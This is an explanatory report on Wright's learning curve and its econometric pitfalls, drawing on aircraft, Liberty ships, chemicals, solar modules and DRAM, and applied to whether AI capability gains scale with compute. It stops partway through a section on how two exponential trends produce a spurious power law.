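# Learning-curve evidence on whether AI capability gains scale with compute use

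## What a learning curve measures and what is being asked about AI

A learning curve relates a producer's unit cost, or another measure of its performance, to its accumulated experience, which most studies measure as total output to date. The best-known early curves come from aircraft factories, and economists have argued for decades over how much of the fall in cost came from learning, how much from larger production runs and how much from the passage of time. A similar question arises with artificial intelligence. Developers use more computing power ("compute") every year, and each year's models can do more than the last, but these two trends alone don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra compute.

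### Wright's aircraft

Theodore P. Wright, director of engineering at the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. He had begun his studies in 1922, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US Air Force thesis (Colasuonno, 1967). *Learning by New Experiences*, Mishina's essay on Boeing's wartime bomber plant, describes Wright's graphs, which plotted cost, or one of its components, against each plane's sequence number (first, second, third and so on). The line dropped steeply and then flattened, but on logarithmic paper it was straight.

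A straight line on log-log paper means that every doubling of output lowers cost by the same percentage. Wright found that labour hours fell by about 20% with each doubling. In *Profit from the Learning Curve*, Hirschmann (1964) gives the example that the eighth plane needs 80% of the labour of the fourth, and the hundredth 80% of the labour of the fiftieth. Wright also found that material and overhead costs fell as quantity rose.

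Wright had data on few planes. Mishina notes that, after years of collecting, one of Wright's series covered fewer than 150 planes and another fewer than 40. Wright also assumed that no major changes occurred during construction. He gave his total-cost curve a new slope at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th unit, though the last two are far beyond the range of those series.

The passage that Mishina quotes gives four causes. Workmen became more proficient, fewer changes confused them, the factory spread the time for setting up machines and fixtures over more planes, and better tooling and standard procedures let it employ less skilled labour. Proficiency is plainly learning, but any large batch spreads set-up time, whether or not anybody learns anything. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, counts three explanations in Wright and finds that only one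 is unambiguously a source of organizational learning, while the others fit ordinary economies of scale just as well. He adds that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Colasuonno avoided the name for a similar reason and wrote "progress curve", since nobody knew how much of the gain to credit to the workers.

### The formula, and a cost series worked through

The relation that now carries Wright's name is a power law:

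c = a·X^(−b)

Here X is cumulative output, c is the cost of the Xth unit, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is a positive number that sets how fast cost falls. Replace X by 2X and the cost becomes a·(2X)^(−b), which is 2^(−b) times what it was before. The percentage fall per doubling, the learning rate, is therefore

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

A b of 0.322 gives a learning rate of 20%. Industry usually names a curve by the cost that remains, so an "80% curve" has a learning rate of 20%, and a "90% curve" is flatter, with a learning rate of 10%. Some economists use "learning rate" for b itself. Mixing up these conventions is probably the easiest mistake in this literature.

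Solar panels are a convenient example because the numbers are so large. In 1976, according to Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*, a module cost $106.09 per watt in 2019 dollars, and the world had installed 0.3 megawatts. By 2019 the price was $0.38 and the total was 578,553 megawatts. The price fell by a factor of 279 while capacity grew by a factor of about 1.93 million, or 20.9 doublings. So b = ln(279)/ln(1,930,000) = 5.63/14.47 = 0.389, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.389), or 24%.

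That estimate rests entirely on data from two years, and the usual figure is lower, at about 20% (Our World in Data, *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%*). Starting from the 1976 price, a 20% rate over the same 20.9 doublings gives about a dollar per watt, more than two and a half times the actual price, even though the gap between the two rates looks small. *Learning by doing* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) makes the general point that huge errors look small on a logarithmic scale.

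The solar series also differs in kind from Wright's because it tracks prices, which include profit margins, for a whole world industry that kept building new factories. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, Wright's conjecture concerned a given model of plane in a given plant. Mishina's bomber data come much closer to that. For the 40 months from September 1941 to December 1944, he relates the direct labour hours in each B-17 airframe to the cumulative number of planes, and the simplest fit gives b = 0.472. Since 2^(−0.472) is 0.721, each doubling of cumulative output was associated with 27.9% fewer hours per airframe.

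Even with a single plant and a single product, the analyst has to define c and X. Wright, in Colasuonno's account, plotted the average labour cost of all planes up to the Xth, whereas J. R. Crawford, working from Second World War data, applied the same formula to the hours for the Xth plane alone. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cumulative Average Formulation* gives an example of the averaging version. On a 90% curve, if the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Subtracting the totals shows that units 11 to 20 cost an average of $80 each, and units 21 to 40 an average of $72. Both ways of counting give a 10% fall per doubling here, but using the $81 average as the current cost of production would overstate it.

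Where the count starts also matters, often more. Boeing built 6,981 B-17s, including 134 prototypes and early versions that preceded the production model. If X starts at zero with the production model, it doubled about ten times between the first five deliveries and the end of the programme. If X includes the 134 earlier planes, it doubled fewer than six times over the same period. The fall in hours is the same either way, so fewer doublings mean a much steeper curve. A Stanford Research Institute study dealt with this by adding a constant to X for the experience a producer brings from similar products. One writer cited by Colasuonno says the institute later dropped the formula because the constant was too hard to estimate. An AI company's count has no obvious starting point either.

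There is also reason to doubt that the line is straight. Asher (1956) examined this for the RAND Corporation in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*. One of his arguments, in Colasuonno's summary, is that if a total is the sum of several parts and follows an exact power law, all the parts must have the same slope. But W. Z. Hirsch found average slopes of 87.1% for machining and 75.4% for assembly. If each operation makes up half the cost of the first unit, the first doubling lowers total cost by 19%. Ten doublings later, machining makes up about four fifths of the remaining cost, and the next doubling lowers the total by only 15%. The total falls more slowly because machining makes up more of it, even though each operation still improves at its original rate.

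### Experience, scale and time

Cumulative output is a stock that never goes down, while output per month is a flow. Economies of scale concern the flow. A plant may have lower unit costs because it is producing a lot now, regardless of how much it produced before. The classic case is Adam Smith's pin factory, where ten workers made more than 48,000 pins a day. Mishina sets this example beside Wright's list of causes. Wright may not have cared much about the difference between cumulative output and the rate of output. He labelled his axis N, for the number of the plane, and he could hardly have measured a monthly rate when there were so few planes and each took so long to build.

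In a growing industry, cumulative output (the stock) and the rate of output (the flow) rise together, so economists use regressions that include both. Sometimes, though, the flow falls while the stock keeps rising. Boeing's Seattle plant delivered a record 362 bombers in March 1944 and began converting to a newer plane, the B-29, the next month. Labour per B-17 airframe reached its lowest point, 15,316 hours, that August. By December, when deliveries were down to 100, it had risen 39% to 21,357 hours. Under the simple formula, it should have kept falling, because cumulative output was still growing.

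Experience may also fade. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found that a commercial aircraft firm's costs did not fit the simple hypothesis, but fitted much better if older production counted for less. Only part of the firm's experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. If experience fades, cumulative production overstates how much of it a firm still has.

In transhumanist_atom_understander's version of Moore's law, transistor density doubles every two years, with no reference to how many transistors are made. Some economists have also proposed elapsed time as a measure of experience, which Mishina calls learning by thinking. A law based on time and a law based on cumulative output look identical when cumulative output grows at a constant rate g. In that case X = X₀·e^(gt), and Wright's formula becomes c = a·X₀^(−b)·e^(−bgt), which is a constant percentage fall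 in cost per year. The consulting firm BCG, which built a business on the "experience curve", its name for the relation as applied to all costs, made the same point. It also described the opposite case, in which production stays level and the yearly decline fades towards zero. A factory that makes 100 units every year doubles its total in the second year, then needs two more years to double it again, and then four.

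So only cases where production stalls or surges can distinguish the effects of experience from those of time. transhumanist_atom_understander adds cumulative investment as another candidate for the horizontal axis, based on a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which all improvement arrives with new equipment. This measure may be relevant to AI, where a large share of spending goes on chips and data centres.

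### Two other curves with similar names

In machine learning, a "learning curve" shows how one model's performance changes during training or with the amount of training data, not how a producer improves with experience. Practitioners use it to spot faults such as overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. A "learning rate" in machine learning is the size of the step by which training adjusts the model. This report uses both terms in their economic sense.

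A scaling law resembles Wright's law more closely, so it is easier to confuse with it. Researchers train a set of models of different sizes and record the loss of each, a number that measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. According to the blog post *scaling laws*, Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), of the amount of training data, and of compute. For compute, L is proportional to C^(−α), where L is loss and C is compute, which is the same form as Wright's law. If α were 0.05, for example, each doubling of compute would lower the loss by 3.4%.

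But the points on a scaling-law graph are separate models trained by the same method, possibly all in the same week. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas) describes the purpose of a scaling law as predicting the loss of a large model from smaller ones that are easier to train. By contrast, the points on Wright's graph are successive products of one factory that kept changing how it worked, and those changes produced a large part of the gain. In economic terms, a scaling law resembles economies of scale far more than learning; it is like building small and large factories to the same blueprint and comparing their costs.

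Keeping the method the same is hard. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out that studies differ in the equation they fit, the training setup and the optimization method, and that each choice may affect the fitted law. Earlier studies disagree even on how much data a model of a given size should be trained on. The exponent in a laboratory's scaling law therefore depends partly on how that laboratory trains its models.

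### Kinds of compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Inference compute is the compute used to run the model after training. People often count it in dollars or in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* treat inference-time scaling separately from the laws for training compute, and say that progress has partly shifted towards inference-time scaling. Experiment compute is used for the trial runs that help researchers find better methods, and most counts of a model's training compute exclude it.

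Training and inference compute are not fully separate. A developer can run one model to generate training data for the next, so compute used for inference one year can contribute to capability the next year.

Better methods lower the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that compute, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. The best-known early estimate is by Hernandez and Brown, whose 2020 analysis appears in Gwern's *'experience curve' directory*. They found that since 2012 the compute needed to reach the same performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, had halved every 16 months, which amounts to an eightfold efficiency gain over four years. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with four times the hardware operations and methods three times as efficient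 has twelve times the effective compute.

The 16-month figure is a rate per unit of time, like Moore's law. It does not include a measure of how much research produced the gain, which is needed to convert it into a learning rate.

### Measures of capability

Wright measured hours and dollars, and halving the hours means the same thing for the tenth plane as for the thousandth. AI capability has no unit that consistent. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of questions in a fixed test that a model answers correctly. It can't exceed 100, so gains in the score must slow as models approach that limit, however much compute they use. Going from 50% to 55% and from 90% to 95% both add five points, but the second change halves the number of errors.

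Two newer measures are designed to avoid the ceiling. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes, regardless of how long the model takes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model.

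OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated their time horizons at 3.5 and 214 minutes. Minutes have a true zero, so the two horizons can be compared as a ratio. GPT-5's is 61 times as long as GPT-4's, or nearly six doublings. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to GPT-5, the ratio would still be 49.

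The same two models score 125.8 and 150.0 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The percentage difference between these scores isn't meaningful, because the zero of the index is a convention, as it is for temperature in Celsius. The second score is 19% higher than the first, but adding 100 to every score would reduce that to 11%, and subtracting 100 would raise it to 94%, without changing the order of the models or the gaps between them. Readers can use the difference of 24.2 points, and perhaps a rate such as points per year or points per doubling of compute, but they can't use the index to calculate a learning rate in Wright's sense, which is a constant percentage per doubling.

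Plotting the time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes gives a slope that can be read as an exponent. A plot of the ECI should use a logarithmic axis for compute only. The two slopes have different units, so their sizes can't be compared. Neither slope would isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI changed its methods as well as the amount of compute it used between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Five questions in one

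Whether AI gains "scale with compute" can mean at least five things, and they call for different data.

Scaling laws describe how much better the same kind of model gets when a developer trains it with more compute, for example ten times as much. They do not include accumulated experience as a variable.

The developer might instead keep its training runs the same size and do more research. The stock is then cumulative research input, which combines researchers' work and experiment compute, and the result is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. The usual summary is r, the returns to research, defined as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If the ImageNet researchers' cumulative input had doubled every 16 months, as efficiency did, r would be 1, whereas if it had doubled every 8 months, r would be one half.

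A third question, about use, is the closest to Wright's own. A company that has served a great many tokens may have learned to serve them cheaply. Its costs may also have fallen because its data centres are larger or because it bought better chips, which raises nearly the same dispute as before over whether learning or scale lowers costs.

Compute per task is a separate variable. An experimenter can test its effect by letting one finished model use ten times as many tokens on each problem and counting how many more problems it solves. Because the experimenter sets the budget and the model stays the same, the curve shows what more spending buys at a given moment.

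Finally, an AI agent may set its own budget by deciding how many tokens to use, whether to start further agents, which experiments to run and which paid services to call. The resources it uses then depend on the task. If it uses the most resources on the hardest problems, it will tend to get its worst results where it used the most, even if every extra token improved its chances.

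## Separating learning from economies of scale

Wright's plot has only cumulative output on its horizontal axis, so its slope also reflects anything else that lowered costs as more planes were built. To separate learning from economies of scale, economists start with a formula for how a firm turns inputs into output, derive the unit cost from it, and fit an equation that includes both cumulative and current output. Current output, Q in the formulas below, is a quantity per unit of time, although Langlois (1999) points out in *Scale, Scope and the Reuse of Knowledge* that economists seldom write it that way.

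### The cost equation

Suppose that a firm's output in a given year is

Q = X^b·F^s

where X is its cumulative output up to the start of the year and F is the quantity of inputs it uses, with labour, machines and materials combined into one index. The exponent b is the strength of learning: doubling X multiplies the output from the same inputs by 2^b. The exponent s is the returns to scale. If s is 1, twice the inputs give twice the output. If s is 1.25, they give 2^1.25, or 2.38 times as much.

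Each unit of input costs w, so total cost is wF and unit cost is c = wF/Q. Solving the first equation for F gives F = Q^(1/s)·X^(−b/s). Putting this into the formula for unit cost and taking logarithms gives

ln c = ln w + ((1−s)/s)·ln Q − (b/s)·ln X

The term ln w covers input prices. If everything the firm buys becomes 10% dearer, so does its product. The ln Q term is the effect of current scale, and it vanishes when s is 1. With s above 1 its coefficient is negative, so a higher rate of output means a lower unit cost. The last term is learning, and its coefficient is b/s because the effect of experience on cost also depends on returns to scale. (In Wright's formula b stood for the slope of the cost curve. That slope is b/s here, and the two agree only when s is 1.)

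To run the regression, an analyst needs unit cost, input prices, current output and cumulative output for a series of years, or better, for several plants over several years. Dividing unit cost by the input price index removes ln w. What remains is

ln(c/w) = α + β·ln Q + γ·ln X + error

The intercept α captures whatever stays fixed, such as the firm's initial level of technology. The two fitted slopes give s = 1/(1+β) and b = −γ/(1+β). If β were −0.1 and γ were −0.2, s would be 1.11 and b would be 0.22. Doubling the rate of output would then lower unit cost by 7%, doubling experience at an unchanged rate would lower it by 13%, and doubling both would lower it by 19%. If a firm doubled both together, a plain Wright plot would show only the combined 19% reduction.

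Leaving out input prices can also distort the slope. Yu, van Sark and Alsema (2011), in *Unraveling the photovoltaic technology learning curve by incorporation of input price changes*, note that the price of solar modules levelled off at times while cumulative capacity kept growing. In a one-variable curve, such a plateau can only appear as a pause in learning, though the cause may be more expensive materials. They added input prices and scale effects to the usual learning curve.

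### Why steady growth defeats the regression

If output has always grown at a constant rate g, cumulative output is X = Q/g, where Q is current output. Then ln X and ln Q differ only by a constant, so a regression cannot separate their effects. It can recover only the sum of the two slopes, −(s+b−1)/s.

In a factory with b = 0 and s = 1.25, nobody learns anything and unit cost depends only on the rate of output. The scale coefficient is (1−1.25)/1.25, or −0.2, so each doubling of the output rate lowers unit cost by 1 − 2^(−0.2), about 13%. A unit cost of $100 falls to $87, $76 and $66 after one, two and three doublings. Because X doubles whenever Q does, plotting these costs against cumulative output on log-log axes gives a straight line with an apparent learning rate of 13%.

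Other combinations of learning and scale produce exactly the same line:

| b (learning) | s (returns to scale) | Learning rate on a Wright plot | Fall in cost if the rate of output doubles at once | Fall in cost if X doubles at a constant rate of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 1.125 | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| 0 | 1.25 | 13% | 13% | 0% |

While growth stays constant, all three factories have the same costs, and an analyst can forecast any of them from the Wright plot. Their costs diverge when growth changes, which is often when somebody wants a forecast. If demand levels off, costs keep falling at the factory in the top row but stop falling at the one in the bottom row.

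Real growth is never perfectly constant, so a regression will nearly always produce two separate coefficients, but they may be worth very little. When the correlation between ln X and ln Q is 0.99, the standard errors are about seven times what they would be if the two were uncorrelated. Most of the information that could separate learning from scale also tends to come from the first few years of production, when the count of X depends most on whether the analyst includes earlier products. For example, if a new factory's output grows by 40% a year, the ratio of cumulative output to that year's output is 0.7 at the start of the second year, 1.2 a year later and 2.4 by the tenth year, close to its limit of 2.5.

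Solar module prices show that a good fit proves little about why prices fell. From 1970 to 2012, prices fell along a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes against the industry's cumulative output, with a learning rate of 21.5%. They also fell along a straight line when plotted against current output. An economist could present the first graph as evidence of learning and the second as evidence of economies of scale. In a regression that added other influences on cost, neither cumulative nor current output had a statistically significant effect.

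Dropping Q from the equation can mix the scale effect into the slope on ln X, which becomes −b/s + d·(1−s)/s, where d is the percentage by which current output tends to rise when cumulative output rises by 1%. If output grows steadily, d is 1 and the supposed learning rate includes the whole scale effect. The Wright slope is correct when production is level and d is therefore 0, provided that input prices are accounted for and nothing else changed.

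### Ships and chemicals

American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. Many yards built the same ship, but they started at different times and worked at different speeds, so their data make it easier to separate learning from economies of scale than data from a single growing industry would.

Leonard Rapping published the best-known early estimates in 1965. He pooled data from the Liberty shipyards and fitted a production function with labour, capital and each yard's cumulative output as separate variables. Each doubling of cumulative output raised the output from the same labour and capital by between 11% and 29%. For decades economists cited the Liberty ships as a clean example of learning by doing.

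The result depends on measuring the inputs properly. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used historical records that earlier researchers had not had. At Calship, one of the largest yards, he found that increases in output per worker were strongly associated with increases in capital per worker. They were also associated with a fall in quality, which he measured by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. The version he published in 2001 still allowed for some learning, but less than earlier estimates had.

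Unmeasured growth in capital can look like learning. With constant returns to scale and a capital exponent of 0.3, output per worker is proportional to X^b times capital per worker to the power 0.3, where X is cumulative output. Suppose a yard doubles its cumulative output five times while quadrupling its capital per worker. An analyst who treats capital as fixed will overestimate b by 0.3 × 2/5, or 0.12, which gives an apparent learning rate of 8% even if the workers learned nothing. These numbers are illustrative, but neither the exponent nor the growth in capital is unreasonably large.

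Evidence from the chemical industry is more favourable to learning. Lieberman (1984), in *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, found a strong and consistent learning effect in data on 37 products. Standard economies of scale were statistically significant but small compared with the learning effect. Learning depended on the industry's cumulative output and cumulative investment, and the slope of the learning curve varied between products with their research spending and capital intensity.

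Using 37 products helps because they grow at different rates and slow down at different times, but it helps less than the number suggests. If every product has its own intercept, as it should when some chemicals are inherently more expensive per kilogram than others, then a product that grows steadily still can't help to separate learning from scale. Only the products whose growth changed provide that information, and the analyst must assume that they resemble the others. Lieberman also used prices, which may fall because of greater competition as well as lower costs. He found that market concentration strongly influenced how flexible prices were.

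Another approach uses data from individual plants. For eight Swedish kraft paper mills, economists first estimated a flexible cost function with a separate intercept for each mill, and calculated an index of cost reduction that excluded the effects of scale and input prices. They could then look for learning in that index. This approach still requires that the mills varied their scale enough for economists to estimate its effect on costs.

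### Solar modules, taken apart

Engineers can avoid some of these regressions by building up the cost of a product from its parts. For a solar module, the basic formula is

cost per watt = cost per square metre ÷ watts per square metre

A solar module's cost per watt is its manufacturing cost per square metre divided by its watts per square metre. The manufacturing cost covers silicon, other materials and processing. The watts depend on efficiency, the share of sunlight that the module converts into electricity. If efficiency rises from 10% to 15% and a square metre costs the same to make, the cost per watt falls by a third. An engineer can calculate this without knowing how many modules anyone has produced.

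In an accounting of this kind published in 2006, Gregory Nemet attributed 43% of the fall in solar module cost between 1980 and 2001 to larger plants, 30% to higher efficiency and 12% to cheaper silicon, with smaller amounts for yield and other factors. He concluded that experience in making modules explained these changes only weakly. Part of the reason, according to Nemet (2012) in *Solar Photovoltaics*, is that government and university research programmes, which could not have learned from large-scale production, produced 10 of the 16 breakthroughs in cell efficiency. Almost all of the twenty most important improvements came between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, when the industry was tiny. Silicon was mainly a product of the electronics industry. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, attribute much of the historical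 improvement in solar power to spillovers from semiconductors.

In a later cost model covering 1980 to 2012, module efficiency accounts for almost a quarter of the decline, the largest share of any engineering variable. Of the three broader causes in the model, research mattered most over the whole period, economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001, and learning by doing contributed less than either. Market growth still mattered a great deal, because the prospect of sales gave firms a reason to do research and build larger factories.

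In both models, learning by doing was not the main cause, but the models differ on when scale mattered, since Nemet found a large effect of plant size before 2001. Such differences can arise because the modeler has to choose an exponent for plant size. If a plant becomes 100 times as large and unit processing cost falls with the −0.18 power of its size, that cost drops by 56%. With an exponent of −0.10, it drops by 37%. The chosen exponent replaces a regression coefficient that was hard to estimate, but it may come from quite different factories.

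The modeller also has to divide savings among causes that change together. If better cells halve a cost of $100 and larger plants halve it again, the total saving is $75. Whichever change comes first in the calculation is credited with $50 and the other with $25. Averaging over the two orders gives each $37.50, which is reasonable but is still a choice by the modeller.

An analyst can also combine the two approaches by using engineering knowledge to remove the effect of scale and then fitting a learning curve to what is left. A common rule in chemical engineering is that the total cost of a plant rises with the 0.6 power of its capacity, so a plant ten times as large costs about four times as much, or 60% less per unit of capacity. Restating every plant's cost at one standard size keeps this saving out of the learning rate. Schoots and colleagues adjusted for plant scale in a study of hydrogen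 production with cost data going back to the 1940s. Ouassou and colleagues report that the study found learning rates for investment cost of 11% ± 6 points for making hydrogen from natural gas and 18% ± 13 points for electrolysis. Another study put the rate for natural gas at 27%, but it measured cost differently, so the gap can't be attributed to scale alone. The range for electrolysis runs from 5% to 31%. After ten doublings, the lower rate would leave 60% of the original cost and the higher rate 2%.

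### Adding research spending

Solar cells improved partly because of laboratories that made no modules for sale, and neither current nor cumulative output measures their work. A two-factor learning curve adds research as a second kind of experience:

C = C₀·(x/x₀)^(−b₁)·(y/y₀)^(−b₂)

Here x is cumulative production and y is research spending, usually added up over the years. The exponents b₁ and b₂ give separate rates for learning by doing and learning by research. C₀ is the cost at the starting values x₀ and y₀.

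As Ouassou and colleagues explain, a one-factor curve attributes any savings from research to production. Suppose that each doubling of production lowers cost by 10%, each doubling of research lowers it by 11%, and the two have always doubled together. The one-factor learning rate is then 20%. Forecasts based on this figure will be right as long as research keeps pace with production. But if a government doubles production through subsidies while research does not grow, cost will fall by only 10%.

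To estimate b₁ and b₂ separately, an analyst needs periods when research and production grew at different rates. This is the same difficulty as with scale and experience, and it is probably worse, since firms often pay for research out of sales. Research data are also poorer. Governments publish their budgets, but companies have less reason to, and the relevant work may take place in another industry altogether, as it did for silicon. Then there is the question of timing. If research takes m years to affect cost and a fraction δ of old knowledge becomes obsolete each year, the stock of research is

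y_t = (1−δ)·y_(t−1) + R_(t−m)

where R is annual spending. The analyst must now choose or estimate m and δ as well as the two exponents, often from twenty or thirty annual observations. Many combinations will fit about equally well. Ouassou and colleagues warn of overfitting and of correlated estimates, and say that analysts mostly stay with one factor for lack of data. Even then, the uncertainty in a published learning rate is often as large as the rate itself. Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007), in *Empirical challenges in the use of learning curves*, also criticise how analysts choose models and estimation methods when they derive learning rates from power generation costs. An estimate from a two-factor curve should therefore come with the one-factor result and with several values of the lag and the rate of obsolescence, so that a reader can see how much depends on them.

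### Whose experience counts

None of these equations specifies whose experience X measures. A firm may learn from its competitors, its other plants or an earlier product, and each possibility gives a different X.

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimated learning in the production of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory. It used quarterly shipments by firm for seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. Learning in this industry mostly means raising the yield, the share of chips that work. As many as 90% of chips may be defective early in a chip's life, and fewer than 10% later. Going from 90% defective to 10% produces nine times as many working chips from the same number of attempts.

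Irwin and Klenow found an average learning rate of about 20%. A firm learned three times as much from making an additional chip itself as from another firm making one, whether the other firm was in the same country or abroad. Japanese firms learned no faster than the rest. Experience with one generation of chips had a detectable effect on the next in only two of the seven cases, and both effects were only marginally significant.

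One can model a firm's effective experience as its own cumulative output plus a third of everyone else's. A firm with 10% of world output then has an effective experience of 10 + 90/3 = 40, three quarters of which comes from its competitors. If the firm alone doubles its cumulative output, its effective experience rises from 40 to 50, and at a 20% learning rate its cost falls by only 7%. If the whole industry doubles its cumulative output, the firm's cost falls by the full 20%. For a small firm, a modest spillover per chip can therefore matter more than the firm's own experience.

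Irwin and Klenow also traced the source of the industry's usual learning rate, 28%. A 1983 government report had taken it from a magazine article and a Commerce Department study. The Commerce Department had calculated it from annual data for 1964 to 1975, published in an investment bank's newsletter. The calculation compared the average price of integrated circuits with total output and controlled for nothing else. The output data probably covered only American production. Economists nonetheless used the 28% figure to simulate trade policy for a particular memory chip.

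Even within a firm, the right boundary is uncertain. According to one account of Japanese chip makers, learning transfers only partly between plants because yields depend on local conditions. IBM's engineers, by contrast, reported that their plants in Germany and Vermont regularly compared yields and quickly adopted each other's improvements. An analyst with plant data can test how much learning transfers by including the output of sister plants as a separate variable.

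For a new technology there may be too little data to test anything. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) studies machines that split water to make hydrogen. The two main commercial types, alkaline and proton exchange membrane, use different materials and supply chains. If both types share a single learning curve, building only alkaline machines also makes membrane machines cheaper in the model, even if nobody is producing them. Atouife and Jenkins compare this with using two curves, one for each type, and with using four, which also separate Chinese from Western manufacturers.

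This choice can have a large and sometimes unexpected effect. Suppose that type A starts with 9 gigawatts, type B starts with 1, and both reach 50. With a shared curve, the total rises from 10 to 100, or 3.3 doublings, and a 20% learning rate brings both types down to 48% of their initial cost. With separate curves, A falls to 58%, but B, which has doubled 5.6 times, falls to 28%. Separating the curves slows learning for the established type and speeds it up for the newcomer because the newcomer's count starts lower. Atouife and Jenkins recommend running several structures and checking which conclusions hold in all of them, which seems necessary when the data don't show which structure is right.

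### Whether experience lasts

Benkard's aircraft firm was Lockheed, which built 250 of its L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. Annual output ranged from 4 to 42 planes. Direct labour per plane fell along an ordinary learning curve until the 112th plane, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of the hours for the first. Hours per plane then rose. A strike in late 1977 coincided roughly with the start of this rise, but it had little effect on the production schedule, and hours per plane reached a second peak more than two years later.

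Economies of scale don't explain the pattern either. Higher output went with fewer hours per plane in the first half of the programme but more hours in the second. Benkard attributes this to forgetting and a change of product. Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell and had to train others when orders recovered. Its union contract added to the problem, because one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs that were new to them. In 1978 the company also introduced a shorter version of the plane, with a different layout and two fewer doors, so workers could use only part of what they knew.

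The usual way to include forgetting is to let experience shrink by a fixed proportion in each period:

E_(t+1) = δ·E_t + q_t

where E is experience, q is output in the period and δ is the share of experience that survives. If 4% of experience disappears every month, 61% is left after a year. With constant output, E stops growing once it equals 25 months of production, since the monthly loss then cancels the gain. A permanent doubling of the production rate eventually doubles E and lowers unit cost. In the long run, then, forgetting makes learning look like economies of scale, because experience itself comes to depend on the rate of output. Benkard describes this as a dynamic kind of returns to scale.

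Steady production makes forgetting hard to detect for the same reason it makes economies of scale hard to detect. Benkard notes that smooth military data might fit a 20% learning rate just as well as a 25% rate with 5% forgetting. The L-1011 data are informative because production was so erratic.

Evidence of forgetting elsewhere is weaker than it once looked. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) also reported forgetting in wartime shipbuilding. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) re-estimated the rate of forgetting with National Archives data, which let him control for changes in the mix of products. His estimates were much lower and could well be zero. When a yard switches to an unfamiliar type of ship, hours per ship may rise even if its workers forget nothing, and an analyst who doesn't record the switch will mistake the increase for forgetting.

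### Checks on the data

A useful check before fitting the cost equation is to regress ln X on ln Q and examine the residuals. If most of the residual variation comes from two or three years, the estimate of learning depends on those years, and the analyst should drop each in turn to see how the estimate changes. The best variation in scale is unrelated to how much the producer has already made. It can come from a sudden loss of orders or from plants of different sizes that open in the same year.

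Controlling for plant size may not fully separate learning from economies of scale, because plant size can rise with experience. Lieberman (1987), in *Market Growth, Economies of Scale, and Plant Size*, found that new chemical plants grew larger along a time trend unrelated to market growth. That removes one link between scale and demand, but scale still rises over time, as cumulative output does. New entrants also built smaller plants than incumbents did, so among plants that opened in the same year, the larger ones will tend to belong to firms with more experience. A time trend is also a rival explanation for falling costs, and lower costs can increase sales as well as result from them.

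Inputs need to be measured as carefully as output. Lockheed's labour figures for the L-1011 cover only its own direct labour and omit the work subcontractors did on wings, doors and other large parts. If a firm started buying more parts from outside, its own hours per plane would fall, which would look like learning. Total cost is therefore a safer measure than labour hours, as long as it includes machines and is adjusted for changes in input prices. If capital figures are missing, the analyst can use a high and a low guess to see how much they matter.

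Units of output must also be comparable over time. For memory chips, counting only those that work solves part of this problem, and pricing solar modules by the watt accounts for their efficiency. Counts of Liberty ships were not adjusted for quality, so a yard could raise its measured productivity by building ships that were more likely to crack. The equivalent regression for AI has both problems, because language models change in quality with every release and their developers increase training compute while improving their methods.

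When the data fail these checks, the combined slope may still be useful for a forecast if growth continues much as before. It is better to report it as a combined slope, with a table of the pairs of b and s that would produce it, than as a learning rate.

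## Testing whether experience causes the gain

Even a regression that separates cumulative output from current output can mislead about cause, because costs may have fallen for reasons unrelated to either. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if a product's cost falls at a steady yearly rate while its cumulative output grows at a steady yearly rate, plotting one against the other will produce a learning curve.

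### How two trends make a power law

Suppose that unit cost c falls exponentially with time at a rate m, and that output grows exponentially at a rate g. Cumulative output X then grows at the rate g as well, so

c = B·e^(−mt)

X = A·e^(gt)

where A and B are starting values. Solving the second equation for time gives t = ln(X/A)/g, and putting this into the first gives

c = B·(X/A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g, even though nothing in the derivation makes cost depend on output. A factory's costs could fall along a straight line on a log-log plot even if all its savings came from better machines that its suppliers invented for other customers.

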